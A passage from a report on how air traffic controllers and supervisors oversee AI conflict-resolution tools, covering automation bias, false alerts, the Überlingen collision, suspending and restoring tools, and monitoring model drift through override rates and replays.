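Controllers find 90 conflicts either way, but they overlook 9 rather than 3 of the conflicts the tool misses. A provider that measured only overall performance would see no change, so it needs to measure separately how often controllers catch the tool's errors.

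Across all 12 studies, Rein and colleagues estimated that an aid starts to help once about 65% of its responses are correct. That figure would be a poor pass mark for a new tool because the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%, only 2 of the 34 comparisons involved certified controllers, and all the negative effects came from two studies by one research group.

"Correct responses" also include every pair of aircraft that the tool correctly left unflagged. A tool that flags 8 of 10 conflicts and wrongly flags 6 of 12 near misses is right in 14 of 22 cases, or 64%. Counting another 100 pairs that were never going to come close, all correctly left unflagged, raises that to 93%. When Rein and colleagues applied this measure to Conflict Probe, which warns FAA en-route controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, the result was above or below the interval depending on how many such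 pairs they counted.

### Vigilance when errors are rare

*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, lists difficulty detecting unexpected, infrequent events first among controllers' weaknesses. The second is a tendency to see what they expect to see.

Automation bias can affect a controller on her first day with a tool. Vigilance fades later, after the tool has made many correct recommendations. Signs of fading vigilance would be reviews that get shorter over the months and errors that controllers miss when traffic is too light for workload to be the cause.

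Experiments can hardly reproduce errors this rare. With the invented resolution tool, each controller saw an unsafe recommendation about once in 20 shifts, so observing 20 of them would take 400 shifts. Researchers therefore make errors far more common. Rein and colleagues also included only studies whose participants had encountered the aid's errors in training or at least knew that it wasn't perfectly reliable. We can therefore learn little from their estimate about a controller who has worked for half a year without seeing the tool fail.

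They also required that participants be able to see all the information the aid used, which would exclude a learned model that draws on dozens of data feeds.

### Losing the traffic picture

A controller who searches for conflicts herself also learns where every aircraft is going. If the tool does the searching in a sector with 15 aircraft, she may know the two flights it flags well and the other 13 hardly at all. She can be attentive and sceptical and still respond late, because she first has to work out where the other aircraft are going. A supervisor might notice this when the tool stops and the controller starts reading aircraft labels one by one, or when her handover briefing covers only the conflicts on the tool's list.

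Gaube and colleagues add that automation can disrupt teams that coordinate through shared records. For instance, if software starts updating the flight strips that a planning controller used to mark, the executive controller may lose a clue to what the planner is working on.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested how people recover when a tool fails. They gave 204 undergraduates a simplified sector with a median of eight aircraft. For half the students, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the students had to judge which pairs would conflict and then resolve those conflicts.

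Over three 30-minute sessions, the software responded correctly to 24 of 30 conflicts and failed on the same six in both groups. The students with the highlighting software resolved the missed conflicts faster than the other group. This fits an earlier meta-analysis that Griffiths and colleagues summarise. It found that as automation does more, workload falls and routine performance improves, but people understand the situation and recover from failures less well.

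The experiment tested 204 students, and few control centres could spare that many controllers. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair. But the students had about an hour of training, worked by keyboard and mouse, and met a failure every 15 minutes on average. Licensed controllers have practised ways of scanning a sector, so they might recover faster. They are more likely to show an effect in the same direction than one of the same size.

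Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, tested conditions closer to those of a real control room. Twenty professional controllers at ENAC, of whom the researchers could analyse 17, handled more than 15 aircraft with up to three conflicts at once. They worked for eight minutes with extensive automation, eight with ordinary tools, and eight with the automation back but faulty. In the last phase, the conflict solver sometimes marked aircraft as managed when it had done nothing about their conflict. Such an error is especially dangerous because it gives the controller a reason to look elsewhere.

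The study's measure of performance doesn't show how many of those conflicts the controllers caught. It is an expert's rating divided by the controller's own rating, then by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question about how well she was managing the traffic. If the expert gives her 4 out of 5, she scores twice as high for rating herself 2 as for rating herself 4. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, so fatigue could explain part of any change. The ethics approval number is from 2017, which suggests the data may be much older than the paper.

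Both teams scripted the failures, but a learned model's errors may look more plausible and may cluster in conditions that no experimenter thought of. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), from Project Bluebird, puts AI agents through a regulated assessment framework. This grades the agents' control of traffic, and a provider also needs to measure how often controllers notice their mistakes.

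### Workload

A busy controller may know that a recommendation needs checking but have no time to check it. In that case, she would approve recommendations faster when radio traffic is heavy and more slowly when it eases. If the problem were a lack of vigilance, she would approve them quickly in quiet periods too.

Griffiths and colleagues paused the traffic every three minutes and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. When students rated their workload or fatigue above their own average, they then resolved fewer of the conflicts that the software missed. These are associations, so they don't prove that workload caused the misses.

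Students resolved more of the missed conflicts when their trust in the tool was above their own average, but in the team's previous study, rising trust was associated with slower responses. Too much trust may therefore not be why controllers miss wrong recommendations, and telling them to trust the tool less is an unreliable way to help.

### False alerts and the "cry wolf" effect

Alert fatigue leads to disuse. After enough false alerts, controllers may ignore true ones or respond to them late. If they do, the effect should be strongest at the centres with the most false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for that pattern in American en-route centres. They used recorded flight tracks around 495 conflict alerts, which show how working controllers handled real traffic. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with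 rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that controllers did not respond to. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or took longer to respond. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference version with 497 alerts, also found no link between false alerts and losses of separation.

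The likely reason is that these controllers were still searching the traffic themselves and used the alert as a backup. A controller who depended on the tool to find conflicts would have more trouble telling a false alert from a true one. The same data slightly support this. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system to warn them but complied less with its warnings.

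Counts of unnecessary alerts depend on how "unnecessary" is defined. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts and 91% of en-route low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They judged this by how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. A controller who has already dealt with a conflict may not respond to a correct alert, so an alert counted as a nuisance may still have been correct.

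In an extreme case from West African upper airspace, expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months to be false (*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, 2024). The paper warns that controllers may come to disregard such alerts, particularly if they sound the same as other alarms. This is plausible, although a count of false alerts can't show how controllers treated the two true ones. The American findings don't contradict the warning, because they cover false alert rates only up to 58%, compared with 99% here.

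### What the remedies achieve

Showing the tool's confidence should help controllers focus on the doubtful recommendations, but finer gradations don't always help. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with alerts as more of them proved false, and a system with three alert levels was no better than one with two. The confidence figure also has to be right, and a learned model can give a high figure for traffic unlike anything in its training data. Controllers get no figure for a conflict that the tool misses.

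Researchers have mostly tested explanations by asking whether controllers understand or want them, which doesn't measure whether controllers catch more errors. The ARTIMATION displays made solutions harder to understand. An explanation that shows the wind estimate could help a controller notice that the estimate is wrong, but "Turn right to pass behind" is equally convincing whether or not the turn is safe.

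Asking controllers to decide before they see the recommendation would counter both automation bias and the loss of the traffic picture. The evidence is indirect. Students who had to judge each pair themselves recovered faster, and Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers did better on one conflict without an aid, but neither experiment hid a recommendation until the participant had chosen a plan.

This gives controllers more work, and Griffiths and colleagues note that lower degrees of automation can overload and tire people. For the two head-on jets, three minutes' warning left 20 seconds to spare, so a controller who needs 30 seconds to form a plan would act too late. It makes more sense to ask planning controllers who have eight minutes to do this.

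Planting known errors among the recommendations keeps errors common enough for controllers to expect them. Airport security does this with scanners that insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. With one planted error per shift, a controller would see about 21 unsafe recommendations in 20 shifts instead of 1, and the provider could continuously measure how many she catches. But planting errors is riskier in air traffic control, because software can't retract an unsafe turn once the controller has radioed it to a pilot, whereas a scanner can reveal that a weapon is fake before anyone opens the bag.

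That limits planted errors to simulators and replays, where controllers know it is a test and probably look harder. None of the experiments on controllers described above tested whether such practice helps them catch errors in live traffic.

Adaptive task sharing moves work between the controller and the software according to the controller's state. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates vigilance from brain activity and eye movements and adjusts the automation to match. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* describes a system that responds to workload instead. Among other measures, it shows a heavily loaded controller only critical alarms, which helps if the software correctly identifies the critical ones.

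Shifting work to the software when a controller is overloaded eases her load, but the student experiment suggests that she would then recover more slowly if the software failed. It is also unclear which controller state should trigger the shift. Workload predicted how well students recovered in the 2025 experiment but not in the team's previous one, and Griffiths and colleagues call for more research because of such inconsistencies.

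With a fixed division of flights, there is no need to estimate anyone's mental state. If the controller keeps some flights in her own sector, she at least continues to control traffic throughout the shift. de Rooij (2025) opens a doctoral thesis on air traffic control automation with a warning that people who rarely have to respond will rarely respond when they need to. The experiments on missed conflicts did not test whether a fixed division prevents this failure to respond.

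Lower traffic limits give controllers more time for each check, leave them fewer aircraft to account for when rebuilding their picture of the traffic, and make it easier to carry on if the tool stops. The link between workload and missed conflicts supports lower limits, although Griffiths and colleagues measured how busy students felt and did not test different limits. Very light traffic can make controllers less engaged. Lower limits also reduce capacity. Cutting a sector from 40 flights an hour to 34 removes 15% of its capacity, which may be more than the tool added.

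For a tool that resolves conflicts, the best-supported choice is to leave at least part of the search for a solution to the controller and keep traffic at a level she can manage without the tool. Both measures reduce the benefit the provider bought the tool for, which may be why confidence displays and explanations are easier to sell.

### Does review make a very reliable tool safer?

One side of a long-running dispute argues that human review of a highly reliable tool adds little and can do harm. People are poor at noticing rare errors, routine performance tends to improve as automation does more, and a controller who rejects sound advice has to choose an alternative that may be worse.

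A calculation with invented numbers shows when this would matter. Suppose that out of 6,000 recommendations, controllers catch 70% of the unsafe ones but also replace 2% of the safe ones, and that 1 in 100 of their replacements is unsafe. They would replace about 120 safe recommendations, which adds 1.2 unsafe instructions. If the tool made 6 unsafe recommendations, controllers would stop 4.2 of them, so review would prevent a net 3 unsafe instructions. If the tool made only 1, they would stop 0.7, and review would leave traffic slightly less safe than it would be without review.

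If software checks the controller's replacement solution before she transmits it, most of the 1.2 could disappear. A provider worried about harmful overrides should try this check before it discourages overriding.

The other side replies that error rates leave out failures nobody foresaw. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), by a researcher at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, expects human judgement to temper AI outputs in the medium term because AI has known weaknesses, including biased data and difficulty with unusual cases. It also notes that "glass cockpits", which replaced dials with screens, led at first to a spate of accidents involving automation. The National Research Council doubts that any reliability analyst would have predicted that a construction worker with a backhoe would cut the power to New York's approach control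 facility, as once happened.

Neither side has measured how often licensed controllers catch the rare errors of a highly reliable machine-learning tool, which is the point in dispute. The case against review draws on routine performance and on simulations in which the experimenters chose the failures, so it doesn't cover a tool that has drifted outside its operating conditions. The case for review rests on past accidents and expert judgement. The EUROCONTROL paper offers 165 design requirements and reports applying them to three prototypes. This shows that design teams can use the requirements, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch errors.

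Noticing a failure and dealing with it are separate abilities, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one. The National Research Council rates controllers as weak at detecting rare events but, given accurate information, often better than automation at solving unfamiliar problems. Noticing the power cut in New York took no vigilance, but a recommended turn towards a third aircraft looks like every other recommended turn, so an independent checker is the better first defence against it. Controllers are most valuable when a failure is obvious and unfamiliar, provided they still know the traffic and have few enough aircraft to take over.

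## How supervisors limit, suspend and restore a tool during a shift

A controller who takes over from a failed tool needs few enough aircraft to manage alone. She can't arrange that while talking to pilots, so the supervisor has to limit her traffic, often before anyone knows what is wrong with the tool.

### What the supervisor sees

While a controller sees one sector in detail, the supervisor sees how many flights every sector has now and will have in the next hour, which staff are free and which equipment is faulty. Gaube and colleagues describe dashboards of sector loads that help supervisors decide when to split a busy sector or merge two quiet ones.

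The supervisor also hears from several positions at once, which can reveal a fault that no single controller would recognise. Suppose a room has eight positions and each normally gets one implausible recommendation every four hours, so the room averages two an hour. If three positions report four between them in 20 minutes, each of those controllers has seen only one or two, but the supervisor has seen six times the room's usual rate.

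Chance alone would produce four or more reports in a given 20-minute period about once in 200 periods, or once in eight or nine eight-hour shifts, so a supervisor who suspended the tool every time would sometimes do so without cause. A shared cause, such as a wrong wind forecast, is much more likely if all four reports concern climbing westbound flights than if they have nothing in common. Supervisors can make these judgements only if controllers report the errors they reject. Some faults develop too slowly to show up in one shift, so engineers have to find those from trends over weeks.

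### From keeping the tool on to suspending it

When a controller catches an isolated error, the supervisor can usually log it and keep the tool on. The other decisions need triggers that the provider has agreed in advance. The triggers in the table are invented.

| Decision | Example of a trigger | Cost of acting too early | Cost of acting too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the system engineer | An error that nobody can explain, or a data feed alarm | An engineer's time | Diagnosis starts late |
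| Restrict the tool to some sectors or functions | Four similar errors in 20 minutes, or a storm in one sector | Controllers lose good advice and must remember where the tool still works | The same error appears at more positions |
| Reduce traffic | A sector is above its unaided limit and the tool may have to go | Delays that turn out to be unnecessary | Controllers have more aircraft than they can handle alone |
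| Suspend the tool | Unsafe recommendations with an unknown cause | Extra work and delays because of a minor fault | An unsafe instruction reaches a pilot |
| Restore the tool | Engineers have found and corrected the cause | The fault returns and controllers have to change their way of working again | Delays continue for no reason |

Calling the engineer is the least disruptive step, so supervisors should do it first whenever an error has no obvious explanation. An engineer can often see within minutes that a data feed has stopped. The supplier may also need an early call. After the 2023 failure of NATS's flight-planning system, reviewers wanted suppliers involved much sooner, according to Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process*.

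Restricting the tool by function can be better than restricting it by sector. If the recommendations are wrong but the conflict warnings are sound, the supervisor can turn off the recommendations alone. The provider has to check beforehand that this doesn't also turn off a safety net, a last warning such as the short-term conflict alert. In a working paper on such alerts, IFATCA (2025) points out that safety nets are only some of the tools controllers use.

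How long a supervisor can wait for more evidence depends on how many unsafe recommendations controllers catch and how much they need the tool. The invented resolution tool makes 2,000 recommendations a day, or about 28 in 20 minutes. If a fault has raised the unsafe share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, controllers will receive about 0.6 unsafe recommendations on average during a 20-minute wait. If they catch 70% of unsafe recommendations, the chance that one gets past them is about one in six. If they catch 95%, it is about one in 36. Turning off recommendations for those 20 minutes removes this risk, but controllers lose about 28 recommendations. That is worthwhile in a sector they could run unaided, but it may not be in a sector that depends on the tool.

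### Bringing the traffic down

A sector with the same ratings as in the DIRC example would be rated for 40 aircraft an hour without the tool and 50 with it. If each aircraft spends 12 minutes there, at 50 an hour the sector holds 10 aircraft at a time and another enters every 72 seconds. At 40 an hour, it would hold 8.

The supervisor suspends the tool at 14:00, when the sector is full. The controllers now have two more aircraft than they are rated to handle without the tool, and the next arrives in about a minute. Lowering the limit to 40 does not remove the aircraft already in the sector. Neighbouring sectors have to slow, turn or reroute aircraft that are about to enter, which in this example takes six minutes to have any effect.

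| Time | Aircraft in the sector if entries stay at 50 an hour | If entries fall to 40 an hour at 14:06 | If entries fall to 30 an hour at 14:06, then rise to 40 at 14:12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14:06 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14:12 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 14:18 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 14:24 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Cutting entries to 40 an hour leaves the controllers overloaded for 18 minutes. A brief cut to 30 shortens that to 12 and gives them some spare capacity at 14:18, which they may need while they rebuild their picture of the traffic.

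In the first minute, the supervisor tells both controllers that the tool is off and to recheck any recommendation they have accepted but not yet passed to a pilot. The supervisor then asks neighbouring sectors to send fewer aircraft and calls the traffic flow manager, who can hold departures on the ground, though this might take half an hour to help. If two qualified controllers are free, the supervisor can also split the sector, but briefing them and moving aircraft to a new frequency adds work before the split reduces it.

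Between 14:00 and 14:30, 25 flights would have entered the sector. Briefly cutting the entry rate to 30 an hour reduces that to 20, and someone else has to handle the other five. If the neighbouring sectors have lost the same tool, they may have no room for them. A supervisor who suspends a tool across the whole room therefore can't count on one sector to relieve another and needs the flow manager to cut traffic at its source.

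Reducing traffic before suspending the tool is safer when the fault allows it. The supervisor could ask for the same cut at 14:00, warn controllers not to trust the recommendations, and suspend the tool at 14:12, when 8 aircraft remain. But if the recommendations are dangerous, waiting 12 minutes may be worse than the overload. A provider can make this choice easier by running the sector at 45 aircraft an hour, so that suspension leaves it one aircraft over the limit instead of two.

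Reducing traffic causes visible disruption. On December 12, 2014, a conventional software server that adds live information to flight plans failed at NATS. The outage lasted five hours, according to Computer Weekly's *NATS failure down to bug from the 90s and redundant code*. Airlines cancelled 120 flights and another 500 ran 45 minutes late, according to The Register's *NATS ignored previous recommendations* (2015). NATS (2015), responding to the independent enquiry, *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* by Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues (2015), said that the enquiry had confirmed that cutting capacity to preserve safety was appropriate. NATS had an interest in stressing that finding, but supervisors need to know before a failure that managers will take the same view, because nobody can count the accidents that a cut in traffic prevented and weigh them against the delays.

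Gaube and colleagues note that many organisations have basic backup systems for wider failures, with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely as soon as possible. When only the AI tool is off, radar and radio still work, so controllers usually fall back on older software and manual procedures and handle less traffic.

### The Überlingen collision

On July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided at almost 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), traces events at the Zurich control centre, which was responsible for the airspace. The accident involved no AI, but the control room had lost the use of several pieces of equipment at once, and no supervisor was on duty to assess the combined effect.

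Technicians were changing the centre's sector boundaries that night, a job planned to last about six hours. Two controllers were on duty, and one left to rest at about 21:15 UTC. The night roster used to have three controllers, so two could work while the third took a break. The centre later cut the roster to two, but the long breaks continued, leaving one person working alone. Management had known about this for years and tolerated it. The remaining controller also took over some of the supervisor's duties, which he had not been trained to do.

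At 21:13, technicians had switched the controller's workstation to a fallback radar mode, which no longer matched radar targets to flight plans automatically or displayed the visual conflict alert. He remembered that fallback mode raised the minimum separation from 5 to 7 miles, but he didn't know that the alert was missing. A memorandum about the work stated that controllers would use fallback mode but didn't list the functions they would lose, and neither controller had read it.

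Then the technicians wanted to switch off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller refused at first because he needed them. A few minutes later the system manager, who was about to go home, asked again, saying the lines would be back in about 15 minutes and a backup telephone system was available. The controller agreed. The lines went dead at 21:23, and the backup turned out to have a fault.

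The controller was working at two positions, with different radio frequencies and radar screens set to different scales. A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen, and he spent time trying to telephone the airport. Meanwhile, the Boeing and the Tupolev were converging at right angles at 36,000 feet. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to telephone Zurich.

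The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descend advisory to the Boeing. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended. An alert sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it.

According to the BFU, the visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, giving the controller ample time to act. The causes the bureau lists are the controller's late reaction, the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS instructions, inconsistent rules on TCAS, and management's failure to keep workstations staffed at night. It does not include the missing alert, the technical work or the telephones. This is consistent with the controller's duty to separate aircraft without waiting for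 an alert. The BFU adds that losing these functions need not have reduced safety if the centre had compensated, for example with a second controller.

Suspending an AI tool can remove a safeguard when others are already missing. In the Überlingen collision, the missing alert, the dead telephones and the absent colleague each removed a different chance to catch one mistake. Only three aircraft needed the controller's attention, so low traffic alone does not make it safe to withdraw a tool. The collision is weaker evidence about capacity, because Zurich had not relied on the alert to justify a higher traffic limit.

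### Who may take equipment out of service

Under Zurich's rules, the supervisor decided on technical work that the system manager requested. This division makes sense because the engineer knows the equipment and the supervisor knows the traffic. It failed at night, when the person deciding was also controlling every aircraft in the centre's airspace. A provider could require that someone who is not handling traffic make the decision, and postpone planned work if no such person is on duty. When a fault is immediately dangerous, engineers may have to disconnect the equipment themselves and tell the supervisor at once.

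The engineer's request should state which functions will stop at which positions, for how long, and what will replace them. Someone should also test the replacement beforehand. At Zurich, a test call on the backup telephone system before 21:23 might have exposed its fault. The unit responsible for risk assessment there didn't know the work was happening. The BFU recommended a procedure that sets out the duties of the operational and technical divisions, provides reserve staff and gives both divisions checklists.

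Everyone who relies on the function needs to know when it is unavailable, including controllers returning from a break, neighbouring centres, the flow manager and the next supervisor. Zurich's manual required someone to tell neighbouring centres about the telephone lines but didn't specify who, and nobody told them. People also need to know who is available to help. The centre had assigned a technical expert to support the controller and had a second system manager on duty, but the controller mistook the expert for another technician and thought the system manager's shift had ended.

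Each position also needs a display showing which functions are unavailable. Zurich's software gave no sign that the visual alert was unavailable, and the BFU recommended that workstations show this. A screen without warnings looks the same whether an AI tool has found no conflicts or is off. A line such as "Recommendations off since 14:00, warnings on, limit 40" would make the tool's status clear. The system should log each change as well. In Zurich, the system manager turned on the audible alert at the start of each night shift, and the only record was a tick on a checklist.

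### Restoring the tool

Restoring equipment includes telling the people who use it that it works again. Zurich's telephone lines came back 55 seconds before the collision. Four calls then came in, three of them from Karlsruhe, and the controller answered none. He was busy with the two jets and then the Airbus, but the BFU also thinks he very probably ignored the ringing because nobody had told him the telephones were working.

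An engineer's report that an AI tool is running doesn't show that its advice is sound. The supervisor should ask what went wrong and how the engineer knows that the problem has stopped. "The wind feed failed at 13:40 and has been current since 14:25" is a good answer if the errors began soon after 13:40, but "We restarted it and it looks fine" doesn't identify the problem or show that it has stopped.

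The supervisor can also have the tool run for 20 minutes at a spare position while controllers work without it. If it makes 28 recommendations and none is unsafe, the trial rules out only faults that make more than about 1 in 9 recommendations unsafe. It could easily miss a fault that affects 1 in 50. If nobody can explain the original errors, the tool should stay off until the safety engineer has investigated, even after a clean trial.

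To restore a tool, the supervisor reverses the order of a planned suspension. The tool comes back first, perhaps in one sector, while traffic stays at 40 aircraft an hour. Once controllers have used it for a while without trouble, the supervisor can let traffic rise to 50. If the fault returns before then, the supervisor can suspend the tool again without removing any aircraft.

Supervisors will face pressure to restore the tool faster, although restoring it doesn't end the disruption at once. After NATS lifted its restrictions in 2014, airlines still cancelled 40 flights due to leave Heathrow before 9:30 the next morning (International Business Times, *Investigation launched into UK air traffic control system failure, as flights resume*).

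### When controllers stop using a tool without saying so

Controllers can also ignore a tool that is officially on. Suppose managers want a high acceptance rate, and a controller who rejects a recommendation has to type a reason. A controller who distrusts the tool can click "accept" and then give the pilot her own instruction. The log might show that controllers accepted 90 of 100 recommendations when aircraft flew only 60 of them as proposed. Comparing the accepted recommendations with the radar tracks would reveal the other 30.

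The controller's instructions may well be better than the tool's. The danger is that the sector still takes 50 aircraft an hour because the tool is recorded as in use. That is 25% above the limit of 40 for controllers working unaided, and the supervisor would lower the limit if they knew the tool was not being used.

Nuisance alerts have led some providers to deactivate safety systems completely, according to IFATCA. This removes a layer of protection, but an open withdrawal is easier to manage than a hidden one because supervisors know the system is off and can plan for its absence.

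At Zurich, leaving one controller to work alone at night was an informal practice that staff found comfortable and managers knew about. Because it wasn't official, nobody assessed its risks or planned the technical work around it. Some controllers also avoided the internal reporting scheme because they suspected management might use reports to punish them. Controllers who fear punishment for what they report about an AI tool will hide their workarounds.

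A provider could let controllers declare, without penalty, that they are not using the tool, and have the supervisor lower the sector's hourly traffic limit as soon as they do. Managers may object that any controller could then cut capacity by 20%, perhaps during a pay dispute, but they can replay the traffic afterwards to review the reasons. If the supervisor refuses the declaration during the shift, the sector will keep receiving 50 aircraft an hour while the controller still doesn't trust the tool.

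## Watching the tool's performance over weeks and months

A supervisor can suspend a tool that goes wrong during a shift, but would probably not notice one that slowly gets worse. Suppose a tool's predictions of altitude five minutes ahead are off by 300 feet on average at launch, and the error grows by 10 feet a week. Each shift looks much like the one before, yet after six months the average error is 560 feet, more than half the vertical separation minimum.

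### What to record and who reads it

In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks the organisation seeking approval to decide before launch which data to record. The records should reveal trends that could erode the safety margin and show whether the design assumptions, including those about operating conditions, still hold. The organisation also has to protect the data's integrity. A further objective is to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods (how long to collect data before judging it). EASA says air traffic management still needs specific guidance on this objective, so for now each provider has to choose its own values.

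| Measure | How engineers calculate it | Who reads it first | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Compare predicted positions and altitudes with later radar data | AI developer and safety engineer | A controller may have changed the flight's path after the prediction |
| Missed and false conflicts | Replay the traffic and compare warnings with actual separation | Safety engineer | Controllers prevent most real conflicts, which then look false |
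| Override rate, by sector and tool version | Divide changed and rejected recommendations by all those shown | Safety engineer and supervisors | Staffing, training or the display may have changed |
| Input data quality | Count late, missing and impossible values | System engineer | Data can be punctual and plausible but wrong |
| Time outside the operating conditions | Add up the minutes when traffic, weather or data exceeded the limits | Safety engineer and supervisors | The monitor counts only the conditions it measures |

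False conflicts are especially hard to count. Suppose the tool predicts that two jets will pass 2 miles apart, and the controller turns one so that they pass 8 miles apart. A program that compares the warning with the radar tracks would record a false conflict. Engineers can instead project both paths from the moment before the turn, but that projection is also a prediction. They can also measure errors only on flights whose instructions didn't change. This gives cleaner data but leaves out much of the busiest traffic, where controllers intervene most.

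EASA suggests updating the original safety assessment with data from service to check whether the safety margin has shrunk. For the invented resolution tool, the cautious assessment estimated that 0.6 unsafe recommendations a day would get past controllers, assuming that 1 in 1,000 was unsafe and controllers caught 70% of those. If the records show that 1 in 700 is unsafe and controllers catch 65%, the estimate rises to 1 a day, an increase of two-thirds from two small changes.

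### How drift starts

EASA's 2025 proposal would initially prevent safety-related AI from learning in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A model released in spring would therefore be the same in autumn, even if the traffic had changed. That makes drift more likely but also makes its cause easier to find, because engineers can rule out in-service learning.

*Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) defines drift in terms that also fit air traffic. In data drift, the inputs no longer resemble the training data. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, so the same inputs should lead to a different prediction. Either kind can be sudden or gradual, and can affect all the data or only part of it.

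| Change | Kind of drift | Effect on the model | Where and when it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| New route | Data | Flight paths are unlike those in the training data | At once, in the sectors the route crosses |
| New aircraft type | Data | The model has few or no examples of how the type climbs | Gradually, as airlines take deliveries |
| Changed airline schedule | Data | Familiar flights arrive at unfamiliar times and in new combinations | On the day the timetable changes |
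| Changed weather feed | Often both | Wind values differ from the old feed's, even in the same weather | Overnight, in every sector |
| New airline policy on climb speed | Concept | The same aircraft in the same weather climbs differently | On that airline's flights, as crews adopt the policy |

The airline policy is the hardest to spot because every input looks normal. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey of drift detectors, uses "hidden context" to mean information that affects the outcome but never reaches the model. Its example is a program that predicts temperatures from past records alone and becomes inaccurate because it doesn't account for climate change.

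An overall average can hide drift that affects only some flights. If a new aircraft type makes up 5% of traffic and the tool's average altitude error is 1,200 feet for that type and 300 feet for all others, the overall average is 345 feet. That looks like a small deterioration, although the tool is nearly useless for the new type. Engineers therefore need to break the error down by aircraft type, airline, sector and weather.

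Engineers can look for drift in the tool's inputs or in its errors. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) recommends watching the error rate when the aim is good prediction, because inputs can change a lot without much effect on accuracy. For example, a new timetable might shift 30 flights by an hour and set off an input alarm, even though the tool predicts those flights as well as before. But an input check can flag a new aircraft type on its first flight, whereas engineers may need dozens of flights to establish that the error rate has risen. It makes sense for them to investigate when the inputs change and act when errors rise.

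Engineers should compare the tool's accuracy each month with the previous month, with the accuracy the provider accepted at launch and, once they have the data, with the same season a year earlier. If they compare it only with the previous month, an error that grows by 10 feet a week may never trigger an alarm.

Published figures on how fast a conflict or trajectory model loses accuracy in service are hard to find. The nearest evidence is about flight delays. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021) found that when drift (change in the relationships a model has learned) was frequent enough, as it was in the study's data, models retrained over time predicted delays better than models trained once. It also found that detectors trained on months or years of data predicted drift better. This suggests that relationships in air traffic data change enough to affect a model's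 accuracy. But delays depend on airline schedules and airport congestion, which have little to do with how steeply a jet climbs, so a provider can't use the result to decide how often to check a conflict tool.

### When overrides rise from 8% to 13%

In an invented example, controllers in one sector normally override 8% of recommendations. One week they override 52 of 400, or 13%. The normal rate would give 400 × 0.08 = 32 overrides. If each recommendation has the same independent chance of an override, the standard deviation is the square root of 400 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 5.4. The week's total is therefore 20 overrides, or about 3.7 standard deviations, above the expected number. By chance alone, a week with at least 52 overrides would occur less than once in 40 years.

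That calculation probably overstates how unusual the rise is, because overrides come in clusters. One storm can lead controllers to reject a dozen recommendations in an afternoon for the same reason. If the weekly number over the past year had a standard deviation of 10, the rise would be only 2 standard deviations, which happens by chance about once a year. The provider's own records are a better guide to normal variation than the formula.

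Even a real change in the number of overrides may not come from the tool. Suppose the sector has two groups of controllers, one that overrides 5% of recommendations and another that overrides 15%. The first group normally handles 280 of the 400 recommendations and overrides 14, while the second handles 120 and overrides 18, for a total of 32. A new roster then gives the first group 80 recommendations and the second 320. They override 4 and 48, for a total of 52. The whole rise comes from the roster, since neither the tool nor any controller's behaviour has changed.

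Other records can help to separate the possible causes:

| Possible cause | What else the records would show |
|---|---|
| The tool has become less accurate | Prediction errors rise too, perhaps for one aircraft type or from the day a feed changed |
| New roster | Each controller's rate stays about the same |
| Training course on the tool's weaknesses | The rate rises only among those who attended |
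| Changed display | The rate rises in every sector that received the new display, while prediction errors stay level |
| Storms | The tool spends more time at or beyond the limits of its operating conditions |

A training course that raises the override rate may have improved safety if controllers now reject unsafe advice they used to accept. A drop in the rate, such as from 8% to 4% over six months, may mean either that the recommendations have improved or that controllers have stopped checking them.

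Engineers can find out which by replaying recommendations and checking how many of the unsafe ones controllers rejected. The invented resolution tool makes about 60 unsafe recommendations in 30 days across the whole centre. If controllers stopped 57 of them in March but only 42 in September, their catch rate has fallen from 95% to 70%, whatever has happened to the overall override rate. The replay has to include accepted recommendations, because the errors that controllers missed are among them.

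### Who sets the thresholds and who acts on them

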